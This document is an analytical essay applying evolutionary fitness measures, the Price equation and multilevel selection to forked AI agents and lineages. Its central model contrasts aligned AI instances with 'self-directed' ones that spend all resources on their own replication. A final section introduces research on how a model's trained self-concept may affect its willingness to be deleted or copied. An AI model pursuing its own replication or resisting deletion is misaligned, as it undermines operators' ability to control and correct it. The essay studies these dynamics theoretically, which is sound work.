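Clarke illustrates the missing step with a variegated maple, whose leaves have white edges because of a mutation. The white parts contain no chlorophyll, so they make no food. Now and then a bud mutates back and produces fully green leaves. Its shoots have more energy and outgrow the others, and the whole tree eventually turns green unless someone keeps cutting them off.

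## Fitness when all copies face the same shocks

An experiment on whether notes help agents multiply would need a measure of success. For forked agents, "fitness" can mean at least three quantities, and a clone that does well by one can be dying out by another.

### Copies, growth and new clones

*Per-copy fitness* is the expected number of copies that one copy leaves in the next period. The *clone growth rate* measures how the whole clone grows over time. It is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which the clone's size is multiplied each period. The *clone founding rate* measures how many new clones a clone gives rise to, regardless of size.

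Suppose a clone has 1,000 copies, and each month is equally likely to be good or bad for all of them. The clone triples in a good month and shrinks to a fifth of its size in a bad one. Per-copy fitness is the average of 3 and 0.2, or 1.6. But a good month and a bad month together multiply the clone by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, so after a year with six of each, about 47 copies remain. The clone growth rate is about −0.26 a month. We can't work out the founding rate from either number, because it depends on whether anyone starts new clones from this one.

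"Fitness per clone" could mean how fast each clone grows or how many new clones it founds. Janzen's view concerns the founding rate, because he counted the spread of a clone as growth. An ecologist who switches from counting plants to measuring the growth of each clone has not yet adopted this view, because Janzen would say they were measuring how much an individual grows rather than how much it reproduces.

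Botanists who count each stem as an individual sometimes combine growth and founding in one score. Clarke explains that they add up a stem's seeds and daughter stems, usually weighting each by its relatedness to the parent. An aspen stem that leaves two suckers and four established seedlings would score 2 + (4 × ½) = 4, because a seedling carries only half of its mother's genes. Agents have no such obvious weight, because a model trained on an agent's answers doesn't inherit a definite fraction of the agent's behaviour. It is therefore safer to record copies and new clones separately.

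### Why growth depends on the average logarithm

*Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank 2011) compares two parents. One has two offspring, each of which has two more, for four grandchildren. The other has three offspring, each of which has one, for three grandchildren. Both families average two offspring per generation, but the steadier one grows faster because offspring numbers multiply across generations. The right average for the second family is the *geometric mean* of 3 and 1, which is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. Its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of 3 and 1.

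If copies succeed or fail independently, most of the variation cancels out across a large clone. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, the clone loses about 500 copies in the first month. If a single fault stops every copy at once, the clone has a 95 per cent chance of losing none that month and a 5 per cent chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is 9,500 in both cases, but only the shared fault puts the whole clone at risk.

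Many cases lie between these extremes. Frank describes them using the correlation, ρ, between the success of any two individuals of the same type. The average success of a large group varies about as much as the average of 1/ρ independent individuals would. The 10,000 copies therefore spread risk about as well as 100 independent ones if the correlation is 0.01, and no better than a single copy if it is 1.

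*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) gives an example in which shared risk reverses the result of selection. Animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny weather, which has a 75 per cent probability, nests in the valley produce three offspring each and those on the plateau produce none. In rain, the valley floods, so nests there produce none and those on the plateau produce three each. An animal maximizes its expected offspring by always nesting in the valley, where it averages 2.25, compared with 0.75 on the plateau.

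Brennan and Lo simulated five types of animal, starting with ten of each. The type that always nested in the valley had nearly 16 million members by generation 13, while a type that chose the valley 75 per cent of the time had about 31,000. It rained in generation 14 and the valley type died out. By generation 25, the 75 per cent type had 174 million members. If each animal had its own weather, always choosing the valley would be best, because rain would never flood every nest at once.

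The general model covers individuals that live for one generation, reproduce without sex and choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. The growth rate of each type is

*I*(*f*) = *p* log(*f* · *xa*₁ + (1 − *f*) · *xb*₁) + (1 − *p*) log(*f* · *xa*₂ + (1 − *f*) · *xb*₂)

where

- *f* is the probability that an individual takes action *a*. Offspring inherit this probability but make their own choices.
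- *p* is the probability that a generation is in state 1, such as a shock. Otherwise it is in state 2.
- *xa*₁ and *xa*₂ are the numbers of offspring that action *a* produces in states 1 and 2.
- *xb*₁ and *xb*₂ are the numbers that action *b* produces in those states.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Each bracket is the growth factor for one state. In a large population, a fraction *f* of individuals take action *a* and the rest take action *b*, so the first bracket is their average number of offspring in state 1. Over *t* generations, state 1 occurs about *pt* times and state 2 about (1 − *p*)*t* times. Multiplying the growth factors for all *t* generations, taking the logarithm and dividing by *t* gives the formula. If the states are independent from one generation to the next, a type with a higher growth rate will eventually outnumber one with a lower rate by any factor you choose.

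A small departure from the best value of *f* slows growth only slightly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates the lost growth for cases like the nests, where only one action succeeds in each state. Near the best value, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. But a lineage that always takes the same action dies out the first time that action fails.

### A lineage that needs restoring after a shock

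In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao apply the formula to AI. They define an *instance* as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. A *lineage* is all the instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year.

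These units differ from the copies and clones in the Ana and Bo example. An instance is an amount of computing power, with or without a memory of its own. If an operator doubles the computing power behind ten agents so that they run faster, the lineage grows even though the number of agents stays the same. A lineage can also include models with different weights, so it may be broader than a clone.

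Each instance is either *aligned*, spending some of its resources on a service to humans, or *self-directed*, spending everything on its own replication. These labels describe only behavior, not motives. Occasionally, a failure in shared weights or equipment hits the whole lineage. Its instances can then leave descendants only if humans or the lineage itself restore them.

In one case that Lo and Zhao simulate, a shock occurs in 5 per cent of cycles (*p* = 0.05). In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves two instances (*m* = 2). Alignment reduces this number by a tenth (*c* = 0.10), so an aligned instance leaves 1.8. After a shock, humans restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones. Each restored instance leaves one instance, and the lineage can't restore any instances itself.

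A self-directed instance leaves more copies on average than an aligned one. The self-directed instance leaves 0.95 × 2, or 1.90, and the aligned instance leaves (0.95 × 1.8) + (0.05 × 1), or 1.76. But a purely self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock, and under the formula, a lineage grows fastest when half the instances are aligned.

| Aligned share | Expected copies per instance | Growth factor in a normal cycle | Growth factor in a shock | Long-run growth factor |
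|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.89 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.71 |
| 25% | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 1.83 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 75% | 1.80 | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.77 |
| 100% | 1.76 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The last column turns the growth rate back into an ordinary multiplier. To see why it peaks at a half, put the numbers into the formula, which becomes

*I*(*f*) = 0.05 log(*f*) + 0.95 log(2 − 0.2*f*)

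Raising the aligned share *f* slightly helps the lineage in a shock and slows it in normal cycles. Per unit increase in *f*, the gain is 0.05/*f* and the loss is 0.19/(2 − 0.2*f*). Both equal 0.1 when *f* is 0.5, so that is the best share. More generally, if humans target their help perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself, the best share is *p*/*c*, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. The amount of help doesn't affect the best share, because doubling it would double the shock growth factor of every lineage that has any aligned instances.

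A researcher who observes for too short a time could easily get the ranking wrong. Ten cycles have a 60 per cent chance of passing without a shock. In that time, one instance of the self-directed lineage would become 1,024, compared with 613 for the half-aligned lineage and 357 for the fully aligned one. Self-directed instances would appear fittest on every measure, because the event that kills them would not yet have happened.

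Even after the self-directed lineage has gone, the best mixture may take a long time to win. The half-aligned lineage gains on the fully aligned one by only about 1.7 per cent per cycle in the long run, so it needs about 41 cycles to double its relative size. At three months to a year per cycle, that is 10 to 41 years. If the two lineages start at the same size, the fully aligned one will still be ahead after 200 cycles if there are at least 15 shocks instead of the expected ten, which has about an 8 per cent chance of happening. When Lo and Zhao simulated 200 cycles with six lineages, runs of shocks favoured the more aligned lineages and calm periods favoured the less aligned ones, but the half-aligned lineage eventually became the most common.

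The numbers in this case are illustrative. Lo and Zhao call their results theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, and they know of no record of past failures from which to estimate *p*. Perfect targeting is also a generous assumption. If humans restored 90 per cent of aligned instances and 10 per cent of self-directed ones, the best share of aligned instances would fall from 50 to 38 per cent. If they restored less than about 74 per cent of aligned instances and correspondingly more self-directed ones, selection would favour no alignment at all.

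To see how much depends on such choices, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values, all with no self-restoration and no human rewards in normal cycles. Selection favoured some alignment in only 7.9 per cent of them. That figure depends on the ranges they sampled, so it is not the probability that real AI will be aligned. The worked case uses a 5 per cent chance of a shock, the top of their main range. The reason for using the average logarithm doesn't depend on these values, but it matters much less if real failures rarely hit a whole lineage at once.

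### When every instance makes the same choice

The half-aligned lineage survives because its instances don't all make the same choice. If each one in effect tosses its own coin, about half are aligned whenever a shock arrives. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider what happens if a single toss each cycle decides for every instance, so that all are aligned in some cycles and all are self-directed in others.

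This change removes the advantage of mixing. The growth rate becomes

*I*(*f*) = *f* [*p* log(*xa*₁) + (1 − *p*) log(*xa*₂)] + (1 − *f*) [*p* log(*xb*₁) + (1 − *p*) log(*xb*₂)]

The square brackets contain the growth rates of a fully aligned lineage and a fully self-directed one. A mixture's growth rate is an average of the two, so it can't exceed the higher one. But when instances are independent, the formula averages the offspring within each cycle before taking the logarithm, so a mixture can outgrow both pure lineages.

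Self-restoration also affects the best choice, because a lineage that can repair itself gains less from human help. Suppose a lineage can restore itself with 0.3 of the human capacity. After a shock, a self-directed instance then leaves 0.3 instances on average, and an aligned one leaves 1.3. The best share of aligned instances depends on whether instances choose independently.

| Self-restoration compared with human capacity | Best aligned share if instances choose independently | Best aligned share if they all choose alike |
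|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 21.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

Coordinated instances lose all their alignment when self-restoration reaches about 0.16 of human capacity, while independent instances keep some until it reaches about 0.53. At 0.3, a coordinated lineage has a long-run growth factor of 1.82 if it is self-directed and 1.77 if it is aligned, so selection favours the self-directed one. Independent instances can reach 1.83 by staying 21.5 per cent aligned.

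Lo and Zhao's conclusion that coordination makes alignment harder to sustain is true of the threshold, but below 0.16 coordination raises the best aligned share to 100 per cent. A coordinated lineage with no self-restoration will eventually die out if it is self-directed even occasionally. If it tossed a fair coin each cycle, it would be self-directed during a shock once every 40 cycles on average, and the first such shock would wipe it out.

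Real copies probably fall between the two cases, since forty fresh copies of one model all picked 37, while agents with their own notes diverged within hours. Even a little independence could help a lot. Suppose that in each cycle a half-aligned lineage divides into ten equal blocks, and each block tosses its own coin. All ten would choose to be self-directed in one cycle out of 1,024, and a shock would hit in one of every 20 of those cycles. The lineage would last about 20,480 cycles on average, or roughly 5,000 years if each cycle lasted three months.

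### Where the growth rate can mislead

The ten-block lineage also shows a problem with relying on the growth rate alone. Its growth rate is minus infinity because it has a tiny chance of reaching zero in any cycle, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The single-coin lineage has the same growth rate, but it would usually die out within decades. This difference matters to an operator who needs the agents for five years.

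Frank gives a common approximation for the geometric mean: the ordinary average minus the variance divided by twice that average. He notes that it works better when the variance is small compared with the average. Rare disasters can make it fail completely. For the purely self-directed lineage, the average is 1.90 and the variance is 0.19, so the approximation gives 1.85. That is higher than for any other lineage in the table, but the true geometric mean is zero.

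Small clones can also die out through the bad luck of a few copies. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) studied this by simulating populations that started with 100 individuals. In one set of simulations, they kept the geometric mean at 0.95, so every population would eventually die out, and varied how much growth fluctuated. Populations with larger fluctuations were more likely to be alive after 100 generations, presumably because a run of good luck made some of them large enough to last longer.

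Okabe and colleagues also simulated parents that divided their offspring between a rich but risky habitat and a poorer, stable one. The geometric mean was highest when about 85 per cent of the offspring went to the risky habitat, but the division with the best chance of survival depended on which generation the researchers checked. For agents too, the best mixture for surviving a one-year project may not be the best for surviving indefinitely.

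Another difficulty is that lineages compete for a limited supply of chips. Frank argues that what matters is a type's success relative to the population average, and that the geometric-mean rule holds only in special cases. The ratio between any two lineages still follows their growth rates if a shortage cuts every lineage in the same proportion, but separate growth rates no longer predict the outcome if a company protects its leading model and cuts the others.

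Relative success also explains how self-directed lineages could keep reappearing. In a normal cycle, a single self-directed instance among many fully aligned ones leaves 2 instances while the others average 1.8, so its share of the population rises by 11 per cent. With the 5 per cent chance of a fatal shock included, its expected share still rises by 5.6 per cent per cycle. Any one such lineage will eventually die, but if developers start new ones after each shock, an observer may nearly always find some spreading through the population.

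### Whether the lineage is an individual

*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) argues that selection acts on individuals even when those who face the same risks look like a group that selection has favoured as a unit. They can look this way even if they never interact and each one acts without regard to the others. Zhang and colleagues think this pattern may be common and distinctive enough to deserve its own name. Selection in this model may likewise seem to act on lineages, because being self-directed gives each instance more expected copies but is fatal for a lineage whose instances are always self-directed.

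*Defining fitness in an uncertain world* also mentions a disagreement about what such behaviour means. Cooper and Kaplan, who described similar "coin-flipping" strategies, saw them as a form of altruism because individuals seem to reduce their own fitness for the good of the population. The biologist Alan Grafen proposed a different measure of fitness that reflects the growth rate of survivors. The paper extends Grafen's wider mathematical work on fitness to changing environments and fluctuating populations.

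It helps to use a different measure, which divides the number of instances that each instance leaves by the lineage's average in the same cycle. In the half-aligned lineage, a self-directed instance scores 2/1.9, or 1.05, in a normal cycle and 0 in a shock. An aligned instance scores 1.8/1.9, or 0.95, in a normal cycle and 1/0.5, or 2, in a shock. Both average exactly 1 when weighted by how often each kind of cycle occurs.

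Neither action has an advantage on this measure, so an aligned instance gives up nothing. Its descendants are especially valuable after a shock because few other instances leave any. The expected number of copies was misleading because it left out what happened to the rest of the lineage at the same time. Counting instances didn't cause this error, and we can correct it without treating the lineage as an individual.

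Lo and Zhao keep the instance as the individual in their model. A lineage's size is the number of its instances, and its growth factor is their average number of offspring. It is therefore sensible to measure success by lineage, just as we can measure a family's growth without thinking the family is an organism.

When instances are coordinated, so that all of them make the same choice and face the same shock, the lineage behaves more like one agent than like a population. For predicting whether the lineage will survive a shock, the number of independent choices is one, however many instances there are. But the lineage still grows by adding instances, and it doesn't reproduce as a whole, because no new lineages start after the beginning of the model. If reproduction means founding new lineages, as it would on Janzen's view, every lineage in the model has a fitness of zero.

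Clarke's criterion, which depends on inherited differences among the parts, can't settle the question here either. Instances in one lineage differ in success, because some are aligned and others self-directed, but they all inherit only the same probability *f*. An instance with a different *f* would belong to another lineage by definition. The model therefore rules out selection within a lineage by assumption, whereas forked agents can inherit different notes from the day they split.

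## Selection between clones and selection within them

Forked agents can differ both between clones and within them, so selection can act at both levels at once. If someone has recorded which copies had a habit and how many descendants each copy left, we can divide the habit's spread into two parts without first deciding which level is the real one. The first part comes from some clones growing faster than others. The second, *within-clone selection*, comes from some copies leaving more descendants than others in the same clone. Lo and Zhao's model assumes that within-clone selection doesn't occur.

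### The Price equation at two levels

The method comes from the geneticist George Price, who published it in the early 1970s. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, give a version for groups of equal size. Applied to clones, it is

*w̄* × Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average of cov(*w*, *z*)

where

- *z* is a copy's trait. For a habit, *z* is 1 if the copy has it and 0 if it doesn't, so the average, *z̄*, is the share of copies with the habit.
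- Δ*z̄* is the change in that share over one period.
- *w* is the number of descendants a copy leaves at the end of the period, including itself if it survives, and *w̄* is the average over all copies.
- *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* in each clone.
- Cov(*W*, *Z*) is the covariance between clones. It is positive if clones with more of the habit grow faster.
- cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance among the copies of one clone, which we then average over all the clones. It is positive if copies with the habit tend to leave more descendants than their siblings without it.

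Each copy's difference from the average trait value is multiplied by its difference from the average number of descendants, and the covariance is the average of these products. The covariance between clones is calculated the same way from each clone's averages, with each clone weighted by its number of copies.

The equation follows from counting descendants. If every descendant keeps its parent's habit, the new share is the number of descendants from copies with the habit divided by the total number of descendants. Subtracting the old share leaves the covariance between *w* and *z* over the whole population, divided by *w̄*. That covariance always equals the covariance of the clones' averages plus the average covariance within clones, so the split adds no further assumption about how agents behave.

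Biologists use the same distinction to study cooperation. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* describes simulated colonies in which selection within colonies tended to work against altruists, so altruism could last only if selection among colonies favoured them.

### Eight copies and their notes

Suppose two clones have four copies each. Some copies write notes that help every copy in their own clone. Three of the four copies in the first clone do this, but only one of the four in the second. Each copy leaves

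2 + 2 × (share of writers in its clone)

descendants, less 0.5 if it writes notes itself, because writing takes time. Fractions are possible because these are averages.

| | First clone | Second clone |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Descendants of each writer | 3 | 2 |
| Descendants of each non-writer | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Average descendants per copy | 3.125 | 2.375 |

The first clone's share of writers is 0.25 above the overall average, and its copies leave 0.375 more descendants than average. The second clone is below average by the same amounts. The between-clone term is therefore 0.25 × 0.375, or +0.094. Within each clone, a writer leaves 0.5 fewer descendants than a non-writer, which makes the within-clone term −0.094. The two terms cancel, and writers leave half of the descendants (11 of 22).

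If writing reduces a copy's descendants by only 0.3, the between-clone term is +0.106 and the within-clone term is −0.056. Dividing their sum, 0.05, by the average of 2.85 descendants gives an increase of 0.018 in the share of writers, from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent. Their share falls within both clones, from 75 to 73 per cent in the first and from 25 to 23 per cent in the second, but rises overall because the first clone, where most copies write, grows faster.

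Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, women seemed to be at a disadvantage overall but not within individual departments, because they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, objects to comparing the evolution of altruism with that case. The overall pattern at Berkeley misled people about the cause, whereas groups of altruists do better because their members are altruists, just as groups of note-writers do better because their members write notes.

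The writers break even at a cost of 0.5 because a quarter of the variation in writing lies between the clones. Frank's *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls this fraction *r* and shows that it plays the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's theory of kin selection. A habit spreads if *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost to the copy that has it. Here *b* is 2, the number of extra descendants a copy would leave if its clone went from no writers to all writers, so *r* × *b* is 0.5.

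If every clone started from one copy and all its forks kept that copy's habit, each clone would be all writers or all non-writers. All the variation would then lie between clones, *r* would be 1, and writing would spread at any cost below 2. A bottleneck has this effect in biology, and Shelton and Michod explain in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2020) that the bottleneck itself can evolve through selection between groups.

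Without new clones, the writers' success is temporary. If the same rule applies every period with a penalty of 0.3, the writers' share peaks at about 57 per cent after six periods and falls just below half after eleven. By then the first clone makes up 97 per cent of all copies. That leaves almost no variation between clones to help the writers, and their share within the first clone keeps falling.

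The operator can also remove the writers' advantage from the start. Suppose that after each period it closes copies at random until each clone has four. Both clones then grow equally, so the between-clone term is zero. On average, writers fall from 50 to 48 per cent in the first period instead of rising to 52. Giving every clone the same computing budget therefore selects against sharing notes here.

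The between-clone term measures how much each clone grows in one period, not how often it founds new clones. To study founding with the equation, a researcher would have to treat each clone as a single unit and count its daughter clones.

### When competition among the parts helps the whole

In the example, the two levels of selection work against each other, as many biologists expect they usually do. Clarke quotes Richard Michod and Aurora Nedelcu, who write that conflicts "must be mediated" before a group of cells can become a true individual. She also quotes Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, who accept that a group is adapted as a unit only if selection within it has completely stopped. Leo Buss is harder to place, because Clarke cites the same 1983 paper by him both for the claim that cooperation requires something to stop cheats and for the claim that selection inside an organism helps useful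 variants to spread.

Gardner's reason for the strict view is mathematical. Natural selection favours whatever makes groups more successful if there is no selection within them, but selection within groups can favour traits that harm the group or remove traits that help it. The note-writers are an example. At a cost of 0.6, clones with more writers still grow faster, but writers fall from 50 to about 49 per cent of the population.

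Clarke argues that competition among a plant's parts can benefit the plant. Mutations make the parts differ, and shoots compete for light and nutrients. An efficient shoot produces hormones, including auxin, that hold back other shoots, so more of the plant's resources go to its most productive parts. The successful shoots' mutations can then pass into new stems and seeds.

This helps the whole plant only if what is good for a shoot is usually good for the plant. Clarke thinks it is. Her explanation, which follows Sarah Otto and Ian Hastings, is that a mutation is more likely to break something than to improve it, and a cell that works badly usually harms both itself and the plant. Her table of possible effects is below, with invented counterparts for agents in the last column.

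| Effect on the part | Effect on the whole | Plant example | Possible agent counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Faster metabolism | A note that helps a copy do better work |
| Good | Bad | Cancer, or loss of working flowers | A note on taking credit for a sibling's work |
| Bad | Good | Giving up reproduction to specialised cells | A note that helps siblings but costs the writer time |
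| Bad | Bad | Slower metabolism | A false note that blocks progress |

Selection within the plant spreads the first kind of mutation and removes the last. Both terms of the equation are then positive, instead of having opposite signs. If writing notes also helped the writer think and gave it 0.3 extra descendants, the between-clone term would be +0.144 and the within-clone term +0.056, and writers would rise to 56 per cent.

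Clarke's argument holds only if a plant's parts are independent enough that damage in one doesn't spread to the rest. Rigid cell walls help by keeping mutant cells in place, which is why cancer seldom kills plants. The plant must also be able to lose parts, and conflicts between what is good for a part and what is good for the whole must be rare and mild. Animals mostly fail these conditions because their organs depend on one another. A shoot that saves energy by making poor flowers is a borderline case, since it harms the plant only if the plant needs seeds.

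She also finds support in the structure of growing tips. In ferns, all the cells of a shoot come from a single cell at its tip. Conifers have a pool of such cells, and flowering plants have several layers, each with its own pool. Cells at the tip can compete only if there are several of them, so Clarke suggests that flowering plants may have evolved this structure because the competition benefits them. This is only one possible explanation. Edward Klekowski, whose work she discusses, argues that the layers protect faulty cells from competition and look like a disadvantage. Mario Pineda-Krch and Torbjörn Fagerström suggest, based on a model, that the layers help remove harmful mutations.

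Direct evidence of selection within clones is limited. Clarke mentions an experiment in which a red seaweed adapted to changing conditions without sex, through differences that arose within a clone. She also describes goldenrod clones in one patch that are typically 200 to 400 years old and well adapted to local conditions. Only eight to 25 generations of clones have lived there since the last glaciation, which seems too few for sexual reproduction to explain how well adapted they are. But several botanists, including Harper, have doubted that selection within plants matters much for evolution. Clarke says whether it happens is an empirical question, and that her argument is about what would follow if it does.

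She and Gardner disagree less than it first appears. He gives the condition under which selection reliably favours what is good for the group. She claims only that selection within a plant can do more good than harm, which could be true even when that condition isn't met. For agents, the balance of good and harm will depend on how the operator chooses which copies to fork. If the operator rewards work that helps the whole project, selection at the two levels will mostly favour the same behaviour, but if copies can raise their scores by taking credit for one another's work, it will favour different behaviour at each level.

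### Branches of a research agent

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers tested a form of competition among an agent's branches (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026, *Fork-and-Flush*). Their agents write a program, submit it for a score and keep revising it, sometimes for days. The team found that agents tend to get stuck. Eight separate runs of one agent on the same programming problem ended with best scores between 68 and 100, and the gaps persisted after much more computing. Another model's comparison of the programs suggested that each run had mostly kept refining similar ideas.

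Their remedy begins with four agents, each in an empty folder. After each has used about 6 per cent of the total budget, the software keeps the one with the highest score and drops the others. The winner works alone until the run has used a third of its budget. The software then makes four branches from it. Each branch gets a copy of the files but starts a new conversation, which is the "flush". The best branch continues and the others stop. The software repeats the branching and selection when the run has used two-thirds of its budget.

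The team compared this method with two alternatives on 13 tasks, giving each method the same budget. They also tested branching and clearing the conversation separately on 11 of the tasks. The scores below are averages, scaled so that the worst run on each task scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Method | 13 tasks | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter, separate runs | 0.54 | Not reported |
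| Clearing the conversation without branching | Not tested | 0.55 |
| Branching without clearing the conversation | Not tested | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. On the other, a code-breaking task with 200 puzzles, a single long run solved 155 on average and fork-and-flush solved 145. Branching alone and clearing the conversation alone also did worse than the single run, so uninterrupted work may have been especially valuable there.

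In this experiment, a branch's score determines whether it continues, a step that was missing from the work on island agents and simulated societies. The branches inherit files, the files affect the score, and later branches inherit the winner's files. All three conditions for natural selection are therefore present, although the population is tiny and the process lasts only a few rounds.

Within-clone selection is especially clear in one run, where the task was to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle. The team measured how far each new program moved from earlier ideas, in units of the typical change between consecutive submissions in ordinary runs. After a fork late in the run, three branches moved no more than one unit. The fourth moved 43 units in its first submission, won, and finished with a score of 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs.

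In the Price equation, the new approach starts with a share of 0.25, because one of the four branches has it. That branch leaves one descendant and the others leave none, so the average is 0.25. The covariance between having the new approach and number of descendants is 0.1875. Dividing this by the average gives a change of 0.75, so the new approach goes from 25 to 100 per cent entirely through selection within one clone.

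If we define clones by their first memory store, the opening round differs from the later ones. The four agents start in empty folders, so they belong to four clones, and choosing among them is selection between clones. If we define clones by their weights, all the branches in every round belong to one clone, so all the selection is within it.

Selection also requires the branches to differ, and how much they differ depends on the difficulty of the task. Cai and colleagues tested three smaller models on logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables. Repeated runs gave similar results when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard for the model. The results differed most when the model did about half as well as a specialised solver. Within-clone selection would therefore have little variation to act on in routine jobs that every copy can do, or in jobs that none can.

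### Whether dropping a branch is a death

When a round ends, three branches stop for good. Each had its own files and conversation, so someone counting copies will record three deaths, while someone counting clones may see pruning. Clarke describes how plants shed leaves shaded by higher branches, and notes that a plant can survive the death of almost all its parts if it keeps a few growing cells with enough resources. The research agent can similarly survive its losses because every branch has a copy of the same starting files and the software keeps a protected copy of the best result so far.

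The agent loses more when the dropped branch has diverged further. In the packing task, the three dropped branches had hardly diverged, and the winner had inherited the same files, so little of value was lost. In the opening round, a dropped agent may have found an approach that none of the others has. If we define clones by first memory, its whole clone dies out too.

Pruning can end a lineage in plants too. Cutting a branch off an old oak prunes the tree, but it also ends what Godfrey-Smith counts as a separate evolutionary lineage. The same event can therefore be pruning at one level and a death at another. In the Price equation, the branch has no descendants whichever term we use.

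On the usual schedule, this pruning gives twelve branches about 6 per cent of the budget each and drops nine, so about 54 per cent of the budget goes to branches that do not continue. The average scores suggest that this is usually worthwhile. But because each branch has so little time, the method may drop ideas that start slowly and would have done better later.

### How the split depends on the groups

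The Price equation splits selection into a part between groups and a part within them, however we define the groups. Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the groups don't need any spatial or biological meaning. We can see the effect of the grouping by regrouping, only in our records, the eight copies from the example in which writing lowers fitness by 0.3. Every copy still leaves the same number of descendants.

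| How we group the copies | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clones | +0.106 | −0.056 | +0.050 |
| Writers in one group and non-writers in the other | +0.050 | 0 | +0.050 |
| Two writers and two non-writers in each group | 0 | +0.050 | +0.050 |
| Original clones after they exchange one writer and one non-writer | −0.019 | +0.069 | +0.050 |

The total is the same in every row, and writers always rise to about 52 per cent. But writing seems to help groups in the first two rows, makes no difference to them in the third and harms them in the last, where both signs are the opposite of those in the first row.

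The original clones best explain what happened because they match who reads whose notes. If we actually moved copies from one clone to another, they would get different help and leave different numbers of descendants. Shelton and Michod describe a similar proposal by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who count individuals as a group only if they affect one another's fitness. One objection is that even a tiny effect would then turn a case with no group selection into one with a great deal of it.

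Even when copies are grouped into the right clones, the between-clone term doesn't show that belonging to a clone matters. Suppose the notes are private and bring each writer 0.5 extra descendants without helping anyone else. The first clone will still grow faster because it has more writers. The between-clone term is +0.031 and the within-clone term +0.094, so differences between clones account for a quarter of the selection in the equation. Yet each copy would do equally well in either clone. Shelton and Michod give the example of deer herds in which fast individuals survive more often. A herd with more fast deer does better, even if being in that herd makes no difference to any deer's chances.

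*Contextual analysis* handles this case better. It estimates how much a copy's success depends on its own habit and how much on the average habit in its clone. For private notes, the clone's effect is zero. For shared notes, when writing them lowers a copy's own success by 0.3, the clone contributes +0.125 and the copy's own writing −0.075. The Price equation gives +0.106 and −0.056. Both methods give the same total.

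But contextual analysis has the opposite problem when the operator cuts every clone back to the same size, because it can still detect selection between clones even though none grows faster than any other. *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (Okasha 2004) compared three ways of dividing selection between levels and found none of them wholly satisfactory. Anyone reporting such a division for agents should therefore say which method they used and how they defined the clones.

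### Description and explanation

Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Frank quotes their comparison with the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent, which is always true but doesn't help anyone win. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition, but replies that much useful mathematics is writing the same thing in another form. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), which applies the equation to learning systems, also describes its expansion to several levels as "tautologically true".

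The Price equation doesn't identify causes by itself. Copies that write notes might leave more descendants because the notes help, or because the operator gave the writers faster machines. The covariance could be the same in both cases. Okasha and Otsuka argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if we add assumptions about what affects what. How to do this is still disputed. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises their method of asking what would have happened without selection, while *Causal attribution by the chain rule* argues that a related way of splitting change can attribute it to causes quite simply. An operator can test the notes more directly by deleting them from some copies at random and seeing whether those copies then leave fewer descendants.

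The short equation used here also assumes that descendants keep their parents' habits. The full equation adds a term for changes between parent and descendant, which Frank says covers everything other than selection. This term could be large for agents, because they keep learning and can rewrite their notes. At a cost of 0.3, selection raises the writers' share to 52 per cent. But if one in ten of their descendants gives up writing, the share falls to 47 per cent, even though selection still favours writing.

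## What models do when trained to see themselves as one copy or as many

Unlike an aspen, which can be counted as a stem or a grove, a language model can answer whether it is one copy or many, and its developers can train it to give a particular answer. The answer may affect how readily the model agrees to being deleted or copied. If anyone acts on that agreement, it will also affect how many copies the model leaves.

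Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this on five models whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gpt-oss-120b and Muse-Glimmer-30B. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of five accounts of what "I" refers to, producing 25 versions.

| "I" refers to | What else counts as "me" | When "I" end |
|---|---|---|
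| Weights | Anything with exactly the same weights | When no copy of the weights exists |
| Running instance | Nothing, not even another process with the same context | When this process ends |
| Model family | Every model in the lineage | When the lineage has no members left |
| Goal | Any system with the same objective | When no system pursues it |
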